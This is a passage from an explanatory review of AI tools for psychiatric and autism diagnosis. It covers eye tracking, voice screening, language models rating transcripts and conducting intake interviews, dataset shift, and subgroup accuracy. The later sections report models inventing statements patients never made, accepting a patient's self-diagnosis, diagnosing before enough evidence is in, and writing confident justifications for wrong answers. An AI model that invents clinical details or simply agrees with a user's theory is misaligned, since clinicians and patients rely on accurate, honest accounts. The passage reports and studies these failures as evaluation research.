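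In the hospital clinic, the tool flagged one child without autism and ruled out autism in one child who had it. With only nine children without autism, one or two more errors would have changed the specificity greatly. Resnik and colleagues call their estimates preliminary.

Newer reports divide "indeterminate" results into low, moderate and high bands. In the data Cognoa used to define these bands, specialists diagnosed autism in 5% of children in the low band, 25% in the moderate band and 35% in the high band. A doctor can tell parents of a child in the low band that autism is unlikely but not excluded. The high band is easy to misunderstand, because about two-thirds of the children in it did not have autism.

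### Eye tracking and the doubtful cases

EarliPoint, made by the US company EarliTec, records where a child looks while watching short videos of other children interacting, instead of relying on people's answers. The clinician can compare the results with what is expected at that age (Olsen, *EarliTec Diagnostics receives FDA clearance for autism diagnosis support tool*). The first version was for children aged 16 to 30 months.

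A machine can record a child's gaze without a parent or analyst interpreting it. However, clinicians make the diagnoses used to build and test the tool, so recording gaze objectively does not make those diagnoses objective.

EarliPoint's main study found a sensitivity of 71.0% and a specificity of 80.7% among 475 children, according to the FDA summary data published by Innolitics. These figures are not directly comparable with the 98.4% and 78.9% reported for Canvas Dx, because EarliPoint's cover every child with usable data, while those for Canvas Dx leave out children who received no result. EarliPoint missed 29% of the autistic children, and Canvas Dx missed fewer than 1% but gave no result to almost half. Among children without autism, EarliPoint wrongly flagged 19% and Canvas Dx 5%. The tools handle uncertainty differently, with EarliPoint making more errors and Canvas Dx leaving more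 families without an answer. The studies enrolled different children, so they cannot show which tool is better.

The specialists in the EarliPoint study also recorded whether they were certain of each diagnosis. For the 335 children whose diagnoses they were certain of, sensitivity rose to 78.0% and specificity to 85.4%. For the rest, they fell to 56.3% and 68.1%. These figures come from *can a chatbot diagnose you* (Moen, 2026), an article on an app maker's website that cites the FDA's summary. Averaging the two groups by size gives almost exactly the overall results.

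Balanced accuracy was therefore about 82% when the specialists were certain and 62% when they were not, where guessing would give 50%. The gaze of children with subtle or mixed symptoms may be harder to classify, or some of the specialists' uncertain diagnoses may be wrong, so that some of the tool's correct results were counted as errors. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it has no better reference standard than the specialists' opinion. Following the children for several years and diagnosing them again would help.

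The tool is least reliable when doctors are uncertain, which is when they most need it. Yet a brochure from EarliTec (2024) presents 78.0% and 85.4%, the results for cases where doctors were certain, as the main study's diagnostic accuracy, and gives the number of children as 505.

A later version of EarliPoint covers children from 16 months to just under eight years. The FDA cleared it in March 2026, according to the 510k Database. Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* reports a sensitivity of 80.2% and a specificity of 81.3% across two studies. Because this version covers a wider age range, the increase in sensitivity from 71% does not show that it performs better in toddlers.

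### Voice and the problem of the label

People with depression often speak more slowly and quietly, pause for longer and vary their pitch less. Developers of voice-based screening try to detect these changes in a recording. Some calculate chosen features, such as average pause length or pitch range. Others use a neural network, a model with many adjustable connections, to find useful patterns in the sound. A classifier then uses these features or patterns to assign a label, much as Canvas Dx does with its 64 answers.

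Specialists supplied the label in the main study of Canvas Dx. Many voice datasets take it from a questionnaire that speakers filled in themselves, commonly the PHQ-9. This form covers how often the person has had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, with each answer scored from 0 to 3. Researchers often label everyone with a total of 10 or more as depressed. The PHQ-8 is the same form without the question about thoughts of death or self-harm.

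A model trained on these labels learns to predict how someone would fill in the form, which is different from predicting a diagnosis because a diagnosis also depends on the patient's history. If the woman with low mood and a past manic episode scored high on the PHQ-9, a voice model that flagged her for depression would count as correct, even though major depression is the wrong diagnosis.

A voice model that predicts a questionnaire's results perfectly also repeats its errors. Suppose 1,000 primary care patients, 80 of whom have major depression, complete a questionnaire with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity for the condition. The questionnaire flags 68 of the depressed patients and 138 of the others. The voice model would flag the same 206 people, so its developers could report 100% accuracy against the questionnaire, although only 33% of the people flagged would have major depression.

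Such a model might still be useful for people who cannot or will not complete a form. For everyone else, the clinic could hand out the questionnaire, which takes a few minutes and avoids the model's prediction error. To show that voice adds anything, researchers would have to test both the recording and the questionnaire against a clinician's diagnosis of the same patients.

*Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, a review published in September 2026 by Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, included only datasets in which a clinician had conducted a diagnostic interview or administered a rating scale. It excluded studies that relied only on self-report, had fewer than 50 participants, or combined voice with other data. From 2,463 records, the review kept 34 studies, which contained 37 separate evaluations. Only one evaluation concerned anxiety.

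Muntean-Codrea and colleagues also excluded studies in which the same speaker appeared in both the training and the test data. Researchers often cut a long recording into short segments. If some of a person's segments are used for training and others for testing, a model can score well by matching the person's voice to its label, without detecting depression. Such a model would fail on people whose voices were not in the training data.

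Even after this filtering, the studies were small, with a median of 118 participants. In a study of that size, if half the participants were depressed and the model detected 80% of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 68% to 88%. A clinic could not tell from such a study whether the tool would miss one depressed patient in eight or one in three.

Only 32% of the evaluations tested the model on a second, independently collected dataset, and 8% took place in a working clinic or community setting. Nearly a quarter did neither and had fewer than 100 participants. None of the evaluations fixed a model in advance and then ran it on new patients before anyone knew their diagnoses, which is how a screening tool would work in practice.

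The labels in these studies were better than self-report, but some were weaker than a diagnosis. A clinician who administers a depression rating scale measures how severe the symptoms are and may not investigate their cause. Slow, flat speech also occurs in Parkinson's disease and in people taking sedating medicines. A study that compares depressed patients only with healthy volunteers cannot show whether a voice model can distinguish depression from these other causes.

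## Language models that interview patients and suggest diagnoses

A language model learns from large amounts of text to answer in ordinary language. It can name any disorder that people have written about, whereas a classifier can only choose among the categories its developers gave it. A language model can also question the patient, summarise the answers and explain its conclusion, so a single program can do everything from taking the history to naming the diagnosis.

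The model starts from a prompt containing instructions, such as "give a psychiatric diagnosis", and information about the patient. It calculates the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word, given all the text so far. It then selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. "Major depression" appears in the answer because those words are a likely continuation of the description. Developers train models further to follow instructions, and many models now reason in writing before they answer. But a model won't necessarily go through the nine symptoms of a depressive episode or check for past mania unless someone builds in such a step.

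A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different diagnoses on different runs. The probabilities it calculates are for words, so they don't measure the chance that the patient has the disorder.

### What the model has to work with

Researchers test language models on written case descriptions (vignettes), interview transcripts, medical records and live interviews. These tests are very different, as the case of the woman with low mood and a past manic episode shows.

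A model could diagnose bipolar disorder correctly from a vignette and miss it in a live interview with the same patient, using the same knowledge of psychiatry. A vignette would describe, say, ten days of mania and leave out most of the rest of the patient's life, so the model only has to recognise the pattern. In a transcript, those ten days appear only if they came up in the interview, and they may take up two lines in an hour of talk. A medical record contains what earlier clinicians thought worth writing down, often including a diagnosis that the model can repeat. In a live interview, the model has to ask the right question to find out about the mania.

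### Reading interview transcripts

Language models identify psychiatric symptoms in transcripts about as well as junior clinicians, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Künstliche Intelligenz erkennt psychiatrische Symptome ähnlich gut wie junge klinisch Tätige* (2026). The original study, *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026), used three filmed interviews in which psychiatrists spoke with someone trained to play a patient with depression, mania or schizophrenia. Ten language models read the transcripts, while 108 clinicians from three German hospitals watched one or more of the videos. Models and clinicians marked each of 100 symptoms as present, absent or not assessable. Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the correct ratings, spending about three hours on each video.

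GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 72% of ratings correct. The clinicians averaged 68%, with individual scores ranging from 36% to 89%. GPT-5.1 scored 81% for depression, 76% for mania and 60% for schizophrenia, compared with clinician averages of 79%, 68% and 58%. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the clinicians were still in specialist training, and the study included too few experienced psychiatrists to compare the models with them reliably.

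The comparison between 72% and 68% also favours GPT-5.1. The 72% is the best result from ten models in several set-ups, which Lenz and colleagues acknowledge inflates the estimate. It also combines three runs by majority vote, whereas the 68% is an average of clinicians working alone. If the clinicians' answers are pooled too, their most common rating was wrong for 69 of the 300 items (77% accuracy), compared with 84 for GPT-5.1.

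However, GPT-5.1 could not see the patient, so it marked "not assessable" for 17 of the 27 ratings that depended on observation, such as those for restlessness or a lack of facial expression. In the schizophrenia interview, it got none of the nine observation-based ratings right. A clinic that uses transcripts would need a clinician to supply these observations.

Identifying symptoms is also only part of making a diagnosis. *Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sixteen models and six experienced professionals could diagnose people from Polish interviews in which they told their life stories. Of the seven people interviewed, three had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods, relationships and self-image, three had narcissistic personality disorder, which involves grandiosity and a need for admiration, and one was a healthy volunteer.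 Four clinicians had confirmed each patient's diagnosis.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 65% on a score that combined diagnosis and severity, compared with 44% for the professionals. For diagnosis alone, 12 of the 16 models scored 57%. Labelling all six patients borderline and the volunteer healthy would give the same score. The models came close to doing this, recognising borderline disorder in 98% of attempts and narcissistic disorder in fewer than 4%. The professionals recognised borderline disorder 67% of the time and narcissistic disorder 33% of the time.

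The professionals' low score does not show how well they diagnose patients in a clinic, because they could not ask questions and the interviewers had been exploring identity rather than looking for symptoms. Agreement among the professionals was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.11.

*Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models could identify a high risk of psychosis from real interviews with 373 people. People in this high-risk state have mild or brief psychotic symptoms. The study compared the models' assessments with trained researchers' ratings of the same interviews. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had 80% accuracy, 93% sensitivity and 58% specificity. If one in ten people referred to a service met the criteria for high risk, only about 20% of those the model flagged would meet them. The interviews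 were also designed to bring out psychotic symptoms, which helped the model.

### Diagnosing before the evidence is in

In all three studies, the model received the whole text at once. Clinicians learn about a patient in stages and must recognise when they don't yet know enough. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called Safe-Psych, built from 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, translated into English.

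Each note has up to five sections. They cover the symptoms at admission, the psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's examination, psychological testing and other relevant illnesses. The model reads the first section, which might describe a woman who is agitated, shouting and apparently hearing voices. Schizophrenia, mania and drug use could all explain this. The model can now do one of three things:

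- It can diagnose, which ends the case.
- It can ask for specific information, which brings the next section.
- It can abstain, which is appropriate only if the complete note is still insufficient.

Two psychiatrists independently judged whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis and, if so, at which section the information became sufficient. A third settled disagreements over whether the information was sufficient and what the diagnosis was. A diagnosis made before the information became sufficient counts as premature.

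When the models were told only to give a diagnosis, the vast majority of their diagnoses were premature, and these were less accurate than diagnoses made at the right point. Where the psychiatrists wanted more information than the first section gave, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more in over half of cases, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than 10%. Telling the models to ask or abstain when unsure made premature diagnoses much less common, but left many patients undiagnosed.

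Presacan and colleagues also gave models the complete notes and told them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. They ran this version five times with four of the models.

| Model | Diagnosed when information was insufficient | Abstained when information was sufficient | Diagnoses in the correct ICD-10 category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 14% | 60% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 69% | 21% | 48% |
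| Mistral-3.1-24B | 24% | 58% | 54% |
| Med42-v2-8B (medical model) | 92% | 5% | 41% |

The two psychiatrists chose the same category in 81% of the cases that both considered sufficient. Even the best of these models fell well short of that rate.

Mistral looks the most cautious because it abstained often, whether or not information was missing. About 95 of the notes, or one in eleven, were insufficient. The rates in the table imply that when Mistral abstained, the note was insufficient only slightly more often, about one time in nine. For GPT-5.4 it was about one in six. A clinician who saw either model abstain would learn little about whether the note was incomplete.

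Some of the premature diagnoses may reflect prompts that required the model to name a disorder. Safe-Psych also counts "provisional diagnosis of depression" as a commitment, although psychiatrists routinely write provisional diagnoses. The prompt is a weaker explanation for the 70% figure for GPT-5.4, because in that case it explicitly told the model to abstain if the evidence was insufficient.

Safe-Psych is lenient in other ways. The psychiatrists had read the whole note before deciding when it contained enough information, and hindsight may have led them to place that point too early. The model also receives the next section no matter what it asks for, so the test measures whether it detects that information is missing, but not whether it asks a useful question.

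### When a new model changes the patient's score

A clinic that found a suitable model would still have to worry about what happens when the supplier replaces it. *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) compared different software on the same interviews with 189 people, who had each completed the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression form. Lin combined 11 openly available models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 "raters". Each estimated every participant's PHQ-8 score and flagged scores of 10 or more.

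For 330 of these raters, Lin divided the variation in scores by source:

total variance = patients + models + instructions and formats + interactions between these

Differences between models, such as one model giving everyone five points more than another, accounted for 30.0% of the variance in scores. Stable differences between patients, where all the models score one patient higher than another, accounted for 10.5%. Another 15.8% arose because answer formats affected some models more than others, and 8.1% because models disagreed about how patients compared with one another. Even if every component involving the patient counts as information about the patient, the total is only 31%. In 86 new interviews, models accounted for 26.2% of the variance and patients for 13.0%.

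Choosing models with a good AUC does not solve the problem. In typical set-ups, Qwen2.5 7B had an AUC of 0.81 and Mistral 7B had 0.80, so they ranked patients about equally well. Among 100 people, 30 of whom had a positive questionnaire, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. At least 56 of the 100 people would get opposite results from the two models, despite their similar AUCs.

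Updates can have similar effects. Running Qwen2.5 7B in a compressed form with different supporting software typically changed 21% of decisions. Replacing Llama 3.2 3B with Llama 3.1 8B changed 73%. If a patient's score falls from 14 in March to 9 in June, the patient may have improved, or the supplier may have installed a new model in May. Lin recommends treating the system as a new instrument and validating it again after any change to the model, its instructions or the transcription software.

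A clinic can partly correct the problem by giving the questionnaire to some of its own patients and adjusting the model's threshold. In Lin's data, 40 such patients were enough to raise accuracy from 61% to 75% and reduce disagreement between raters from 40% of participants to 20%. The remaining disagreement arose because the raters ranked people differently. Two clinics with ten appointments each could therefore select the right number of patients but choose different people.

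Lin used models with no more than 21 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and had them answer without written reasoning, so these percentages do not describe the strongest commercial models. Larger models ranked patients better but still varied widely in how many they flagged. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so the study cannot show whether they would have been more consistent. The DSM-5 field trials give little reason to assume that clinicians would agree closely on depression.

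### Training a model to conduct the interview

In all of these studies, someone else had already asked the questions. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to ask the questions itself. In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher next time.

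A language model first wrote 48,243 fictional patients, each with a diagnosis, a history and a personality. The patients would reveal some facts only if the interviewer built trust or asked the right question. Gemini 3 Flash played the patients, changing their mood and openness in response to the interviewer. The model in training, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, conducted each interview by text and submitted a list of possible diagnoses and a plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro then graded the whole encounter for diagnosis, communication and safety, with large penalties for dangerous mistakes. Clinicians did not check the training cases individually.

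To test the trained model, 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios and talked to both it and the original model in each one. Another 15 psychiatrists graded the transcripts without knowing which model had conducted each interview. They scored the trained model higher in 46 of the 60 scenarios and rated its list of possible diagnoses as appropriate in 68% of scenarios, compared with 33% for the original. No clinicians conducted interviews for comparison, so the study shows that training helped but not how the trained model compares with a psychiatrist.

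The trained model's main weakness was leaving questions out. In 127 simulated interviews, it omitted at least one critical topic in 61%, down from 97% before training. In 13% of 256 scenarios designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, it failed to recommend urgent care for a patient who needed it, down from 31% before training. These patients had often hidden a crisis behind a physical complaint. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that filters on a model's output cannot catch a question the model never asked, because there is no text to filter. They suggest a checklist that keeps the interview open until the model has covered the required safety topics.

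The simulated patients were easier for the model to interview than the psychiatrists who played the same roles. The trained model typically took 16 turns with a simulated patient and 60 with a psychiatrist. When Gemini graded both sets of interviews, it also gave higher scores to those with simulated patients. The benefit of training, measured in standard deviations, was about three times as large in full simulation as when psychiatrists played the patients and did the grading. The two methods hardly agreed on which scenarios had improved most (correlation 0.09), so simulation could show that training helped overall but was a poor guide to which scenarios it helped most.

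Simulated patients also follow rules about when to reveal a secret, and nobody knows how closely those rules match real people's behavior. The model has to ask the woman with low mood a question that makes her manic episode seem relevant to her, even though she isn't keeping it secret. Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that even psychiatrists may play patients in too orderly a way. A severely depressed patient who struggles to concentrate might not get through 60 exchanges.

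Most participants in *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* found an AI-led interview empathic and supportive. This does not show that the interview was thorough, because patients cannot easily tell whether the interviewer left out an important question.

### Whether the answer depends on who asks

Some people will describe their symptoms to a general chatbot rather than a purpose-built interviewer. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) examined whether chatbots give these people the same advice they give a professional. They wrote 19 cases, each in three versions, as if from a clinician, a relative or the patient, and collected 35,055 answers from 41 models. The questions were about treatment, not diagnosis.

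The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and relatives and in 66% of answers to clinicians. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked what they would recommend, the models suggested it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to relatives and 18% of answers to patients. When asked specifically about medication, they suggested it in 91%, 83% and 79% of answers, so they could provide the information to all three groups but usually left it out for relatives and patients unless the question was about medication.

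Some of this difference may be sensible, since a patient cannot prescribe the drug. The cause is also uncertain. The clinician's version used the terse style of medical notes and named the diagnosis, while the patient's version had spelling mistakes and informal wording, so the models may have responded to the style or the diagnosis rather than to the person's role. Whatever the cause, a good result on cases written in medical language does not show what a patient would get by typing the same problem into a phone.

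The audit included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which are newer than the GPT and Claude versions in the accuracy studies. The accuracy scores are specific to the versions tested and may underestimate what current models can do.

### Over-diagnosis, invention, agreement and overconfidence

A wrong diagnosis can come from several different failures, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

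Over-diagnosis means treating ordinary experience as illness. Zhu and colleagues had experts examine the 15 cases in which Llama 3.3 70B differed most from the researchers. In eight of them, the model had rated normal experiences, such as mistrust after being badly treated, as symptoms. GPT-4o made the opposite error in the personality disorder study, where it called patients healthy in 10 of its 18 answers about them. A clinic needs to know whether its own model tends to over-diagnose or under-diagnose before it can correct for the error.

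Invented details are statements that the patient never made. Experts checked a tenth of the summaries in the psychosis study and found inventions that affected the score in 2.7% of those. Typically, the model repeated wording from the scoring instructions, writing that a symptom was distressing or disrupted daily life when the patient had not said so. These additions matter because distress or impairment is often what separates a symptom from a disorder. Schmidgall and colleagues also counted summaries that recorded a patient as having or denying symptoms that nobody had discussed. Their graders found invented details in 5 of the 60 interviews by the original model and in 1 of the 60 by the trained one. A clinician can catch these errors by comparing the summary with the transcript.

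Agreement with the user is harder to spot, because every recorded fact may be accurate. A man who is sure he has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder may describe his restlessness and lost keys but not his drinking. A model that accepts his theory will ask for more examples of restlessness. Schmidgall and colleagues list pressure to accept a self-diagnosis among the risks their difficult scenarios drew on, but their main safety figures do not report its effect separately. Researchers could measure that effect by giving a model the same history with and without the patient's theory and counting how often the diagnosis changes.

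A model can sound more confident than its accuracy warrants. In the study by Drożdż and colleagues, the models wrote confident, elaborate justifications while missing almost every case of narcissistic disorder, whereas the professionals wrote briefly and cautiously. Consistency can also mislead. Lin found almost no correlation (0.02) between a rater's accuracy and how well its eight symptom scores fitted together, since a model can spread one mistaken impression across all eight. Accuracy correlated more strongly (0.71) with how well a rater's scores agreed when the same request was worded differently. A clinic could therefore reword its instructions and treat a changed rating as a warning, although an unchanged rating may still be wrong.

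## Why accuracy falls in new populations and clinics

A tool that did well in a study can do worse in a clinic even if the software hasn't changed. The patients may be different, the recordings may be poorer, or local doctors may diagnose differently. Any such difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use is called dataset shift. A clinic can correct some kinds of shift with simple arithmetic, but correcting others requires new patients and new diagnoses.

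### What can change

Let x stand for the information a tool receives about a patient, such as questionnaire answers or a voice recording, and y for the diagnosis, which in the simplest case is "ill" or "well". Four probabilities then describe the tool's situation:

- P(x) is how often each kind of information occurs.
- P(y) is how common the illness is.
- P(y|x) is the probability of illness given the information, which is what the tool estimates.
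- P(x|y) is how often ill people, or well people, produce that information.

Covariate shift occurs when P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. Suppose developers train a voice tool on recordings of students, and a clinic uses it for people in their seventies. The relationship between age, speech and depression has not changed, but the training data included few older voices, so the tool's estimates for these patients are poor.

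In prevalence shift, or label shift, the proportion of patients with a condition, P(y), changes, but the distribution of answers among patients with and without it, P(x|y), does not. For example, a tool might move from a specialist clinic, where half the patients are depressed, to a primary care practice, where 8% are. Depressed patients answer the questions the same way in both places.

In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same signs lead to a different diagnosis. The US–UK Diagnostic Project, which Boberg and colleagues say shook the foundations of psychiatry half a century ago, is an unusually clear example. Psychiatrists in both countries watched the same filmed interviews with eight patients and disagreed sharply about some of them. The Americans were much more likely to diagnose schizophrenia, while the British were more likely to diagnose depression or mania. P(x) was identical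 because everyone saw the same films. A program trained on the American diagnoses would have made many errors by British standards, and better recordings would not have helped.

Real changes often combine these types. A telephone line that cuts out quiet sounds changes P(x) and also makes healthy speakers appear to pause for longer, so a long pause becomes weaker evidence of depression. Similarly, if doctors used to mention low mood only when it worried them, and a new record system makes them fill in a "mood" box at every visit, the words "low mood" in the notes can become weaker evidence too.

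### Correcting for a different prevalence

A change in prevalence also changes P(y|x), but by an amount that a clinic can calculate. The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability of illness divided by the probability of no illness. By Bayes' theorem:

odds of illness given x = [P(x|ill) / P(x|well)] × [P(ill) / P(well)]

The first bracket measures how much more often ill people produce this information than well people do. If only the prevalence differs between two clinics, this bracket is the same in both. The second bracket is the prior odds, the odds of illness before anyone looks at x, and it is the only part that needs replacing:

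new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Suppose a tool from the specialist clinic gives a primary care patient a 70% probability of depression, or odds of 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. The prior odds are 0.50 / 0.50 = 1 in the specialist clinic and 0.08 / 0.92 = 0.087 in primary care. Multiplying the tool's odds by the ratio of the primary care prior odds to the clinic's gives 2.33 × 0.087 / 1 = 0.20, or a probability of about 17%.

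Published figures for the autism tool Canvas Dx fit this formula well. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of products with FDA authorisation, reports that the tool's positive predictive value rose from 80.8% in the main study to 92.4% in later use. In the main study, 47% of the children who received a definite result were autistic. For the later data, *Systematic Review of Autism in Women* gives a sensitivity of 99.1% and a specificity of 81.6%. Combined with the 92.4% predictive value, these figures imply that about 69% of the children with definite results were autistic. Correcting the main study's 80.8% for this higher proportion gives a predicted value of 91%. Nearly all of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the higher proportion of autistic children among those with definite results, rather than from a better ability to tell autistic children from others.

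The correction fails if P(x|y) has also changed. Suppose that in the specialist sample a score of 70% occurred in 14% of depressed patients and 6% of the others, who were mostly healthy volunteers. In primary care, the depressed patients are less severely ill, and only 10% get that score. The other patients include people with chronic pain, poor sleep or a recent bereavement, and 8% of them get it too. The first bracket falls from 2.33 to 1.25, and the true probability of depression is about 10% instead of 17%. The clinic could not detect this error from the formula, which treats the first bracket as unchanged.

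The clinic also has to know its own prevalence, and a count of recorded diagnoses leaves out patients whose disorder doctors have missed. If the true prevalence were 16% instead of 8%, the same score would mean a 31% probability that the patient has the disorder.

### Models that worked only in their own trial

The best-known demonstration of how badly a psychiatric model can perform on new patients comes from research on treatment rather than diagnosis. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. They built models to predict which of 1,513 patients would be in remission after four weeks, using 217 predictors such as age, symptoms, previous admissions and blood tests, and then tested the models in four ways.

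| How they tested the models | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the same patients used to build the model | 0.72 |
| On patients held back from the same trial | 0.60 |
| On patients from a different trial | 0.54 |
| Built on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 |

Guessing would score 0.50. Only three of the 20 pairings of one trial with another did better than chance. The trials were chosen because they were similar, using the same symptom scale and studying the same diagnosis, but their patients ranged from teenagers to older adults and their remission rates from 24% to 47%.

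The drop from 0.72 to 0.60, two-thirds of the total fall, happened without any change of population. It came from overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in the patients used to build it. The study may have had too few patients for its 217 predictors, which would weaken its pessimistic conclusion. Each trial contributed between 99 and 481 patients. Chekroud and colleagues used an algorithm designed to limit overfitting, and pooling four trials to get more than 1,000 patients did not improve the result. But a model with so many predictors can still learn many accidental patterns.

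Studies that relied on fewer predictors have had better results. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models of antipsychotic response built on two groups of 594 and 323 patients. When the researchers tested each group's model of remission on the other group, balanced accuracy was between 63.5% and 65.7%. Versions with only eight or nine predictors also performed better than chance. In *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025) started with 76 variables from 366 hospital patients with depression and kept the five most useful. Their model estimated the severity of depression in nine other samples, with correlations from 0.48 in the general population to 0.73 in hospital patients.

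Richter and colleagues' model, however, had a much easier task than predicting whether someone will recover a month later. It estimated how depressed people were at the time, and two of its five predictors, neuroticism and general functioning, overlap with depression itself. In Psychiatric News' *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance*, Chekroud compares small prediction studies to the first phase of drug testing, after which many promising drugs fail.

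None of these studies tested diagnosis, since every patient had already been diagnosed. Recovery depends on the drug, the dose and events during treatment, which cannot be known when the prediction is made, while a diagnosis concerns symptoms that are already present. Diagnostic tools may therefore lose less accuracy than the schizophrenia models did. They still need testing on patients from other clinics and populations, because a good result on held-back patients from the same study is weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere.

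### Another hospital, another scanner

*Generalizability of machine learning for classification of schizophrenia* tested a program that distinguishes people with schizophrenia from healthy people using scans of their brain activity at rest. The program was right 73% of the time on scans from its own site that were not used to train it. On scans from another site and scanner, its accuracy fell to 55%, which was not significantly better than chance.

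The researchers then adapted the program using additional scans without diagnoses, and accuracy at the second site rose to 70%. Because these scans contained no information about how doctors diagnose schizophrenia, the recovery suggests that much of the loss came from differences in how the scans looked rather than in how doctors diagnosed the illness.

The loss of accuracy can also be small. *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* compares several ways of testing models that predict depression from a limited set of variables. The typical error was 5.31 to 5.40 on randomly held-back patients, 5.42 to 5.45 on patients from a later period, and 5.49 to 5.60 on patients from other regions. Error in other regions was only about 4% higher than on the randomly held-back patients. The choice of test still affected the error more than the choice of algorithm,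 so a developer could improve reported results more by using an easier test than by building a better model.

For many tools, nobody knows how much accuracy would fall in a new population or clinic. Morgado cites a review of programs that infer mental health from phone sensor data, such as movement and location. Only 2% of the studies in that review had tested a model on an outside sample.

### Depression in different groups and languages

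People with depression tend to use "I" and "me" more often, and text-based models can use this as a sign of illness. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested whether this sign works equally well for Black and White Americans. They collected Facebook posts and PHQ-9 depression scores from 868 people, half of them Black and half White, with the two groups similar in age and gender. More severe depression went with more use of "I" among White participants but not among Black participants, who used the word more often overall. A model that simply counted "I" would therefore tend to overestimate depression in Black people while failing to identify those who were depressed.

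Rai and colleagues also trained separate models on each group's posts and measured how well the predictions correlated with the questionnaire.

| | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.39 means that the model accounts for about 15% of the variation in scores, and a correlation of 0.13 means about 2%. The model trained on Black people's posts predicted their scores no better than the other model did, which suggests that a shortage of Black people in the training data was not the only problem.

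As one explanation, Rai and colleagues consider that depression may not show in the language of Black individuals. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that Facebook is public, and Black people who face racism may have more reason to keep their distress for private conversations. Newer language models might also detect signs that the study's older methods missed. Both points are plausible, and researchers could test them by running current models on private interviews with both groups. Such a study should also use clinicians' diagnoses, because the questionnaire may not work equally well in both groups. Until then, the result is a reason not to assume that a text-based tool works for Black patients, but it does not show that no such tool could.

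Use of "I" also fails as a sign of depression in some other languages, partly for grammatical reasons. Korean speakers often leave out the pronoun when the subject is clear. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant relationship between use of "I" and the severity of depression in Korean speech, though all the patients had bipolar disorder, which may have weakened the link. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* found that first-person pronouns also contributed little to detecting depression in Chinese. Depressed people often omitted the subject in their posts, and Chinese speakers also use "I" to express closeness to the person they are addressing. A translated tool that kept its English rules would rely on a sign that these speakers rarely show.

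Models may transfer between languages better when they rely on how speech sounds than when they rely on word choice. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) reports that earlier evidence of voice models transferring between languages came mainly from related European ones. The paper's model also performed well in a language of a very different type, and it relied more on how emotionally aroused a speaker sounded than on whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant.

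Voice tools can work better for some speakers than others, even within a single language. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) tested relatively simple models on a widely used set of recorded interviews. The researchers worked to remove false cues, for instance by checking that the models were not detecting depression from the interviewer's voice. Even the best models worked better for young and middle-aged men than for other people.

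### Autism tools and missing subgroup results

Girls with autism are more likely than boys to go undiagnosed, so a tool trained on past diagnoses has fewer examples of autism in girls, and those examples may be the more obvious cases. In the main study of Canvas Dx, a positive result was correct less often for girls than for boys.

Later evidence has not settled whether that gap is real. *Systematic Review of Autism in Women* summarises an analysis of 254 children who used the tool after its authorisation, which found no significant difference in results by sex or age group. But only 63%, about 160 children, received a definite result, and most children referred for autism are boys. With so few girls, a sizeable difference between the sexes could easily fail to reach significance. Resnik and colleagues studied a diverse group of patients at their hospital clinic, including many Black children,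 but had too few children to compare accuracy by sex, race or ethnicity.

*Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)*, a review of tools already in use, identifies subgroup results as the weakest part of the evidence. Researchers had reported stable accuracy across sex, race and ethnicity for only one tool, an app called SenseToKnow. The makers of EarliPoint, an eye-tracking device, had tested it on a second, more diverse sample of children but did not publish separate results for each subgroup. A diverse sample allows researchers to compare accuracy between subgroups, but doctors can't learn of any difference unless the researchers report it.

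### Language models given the same case

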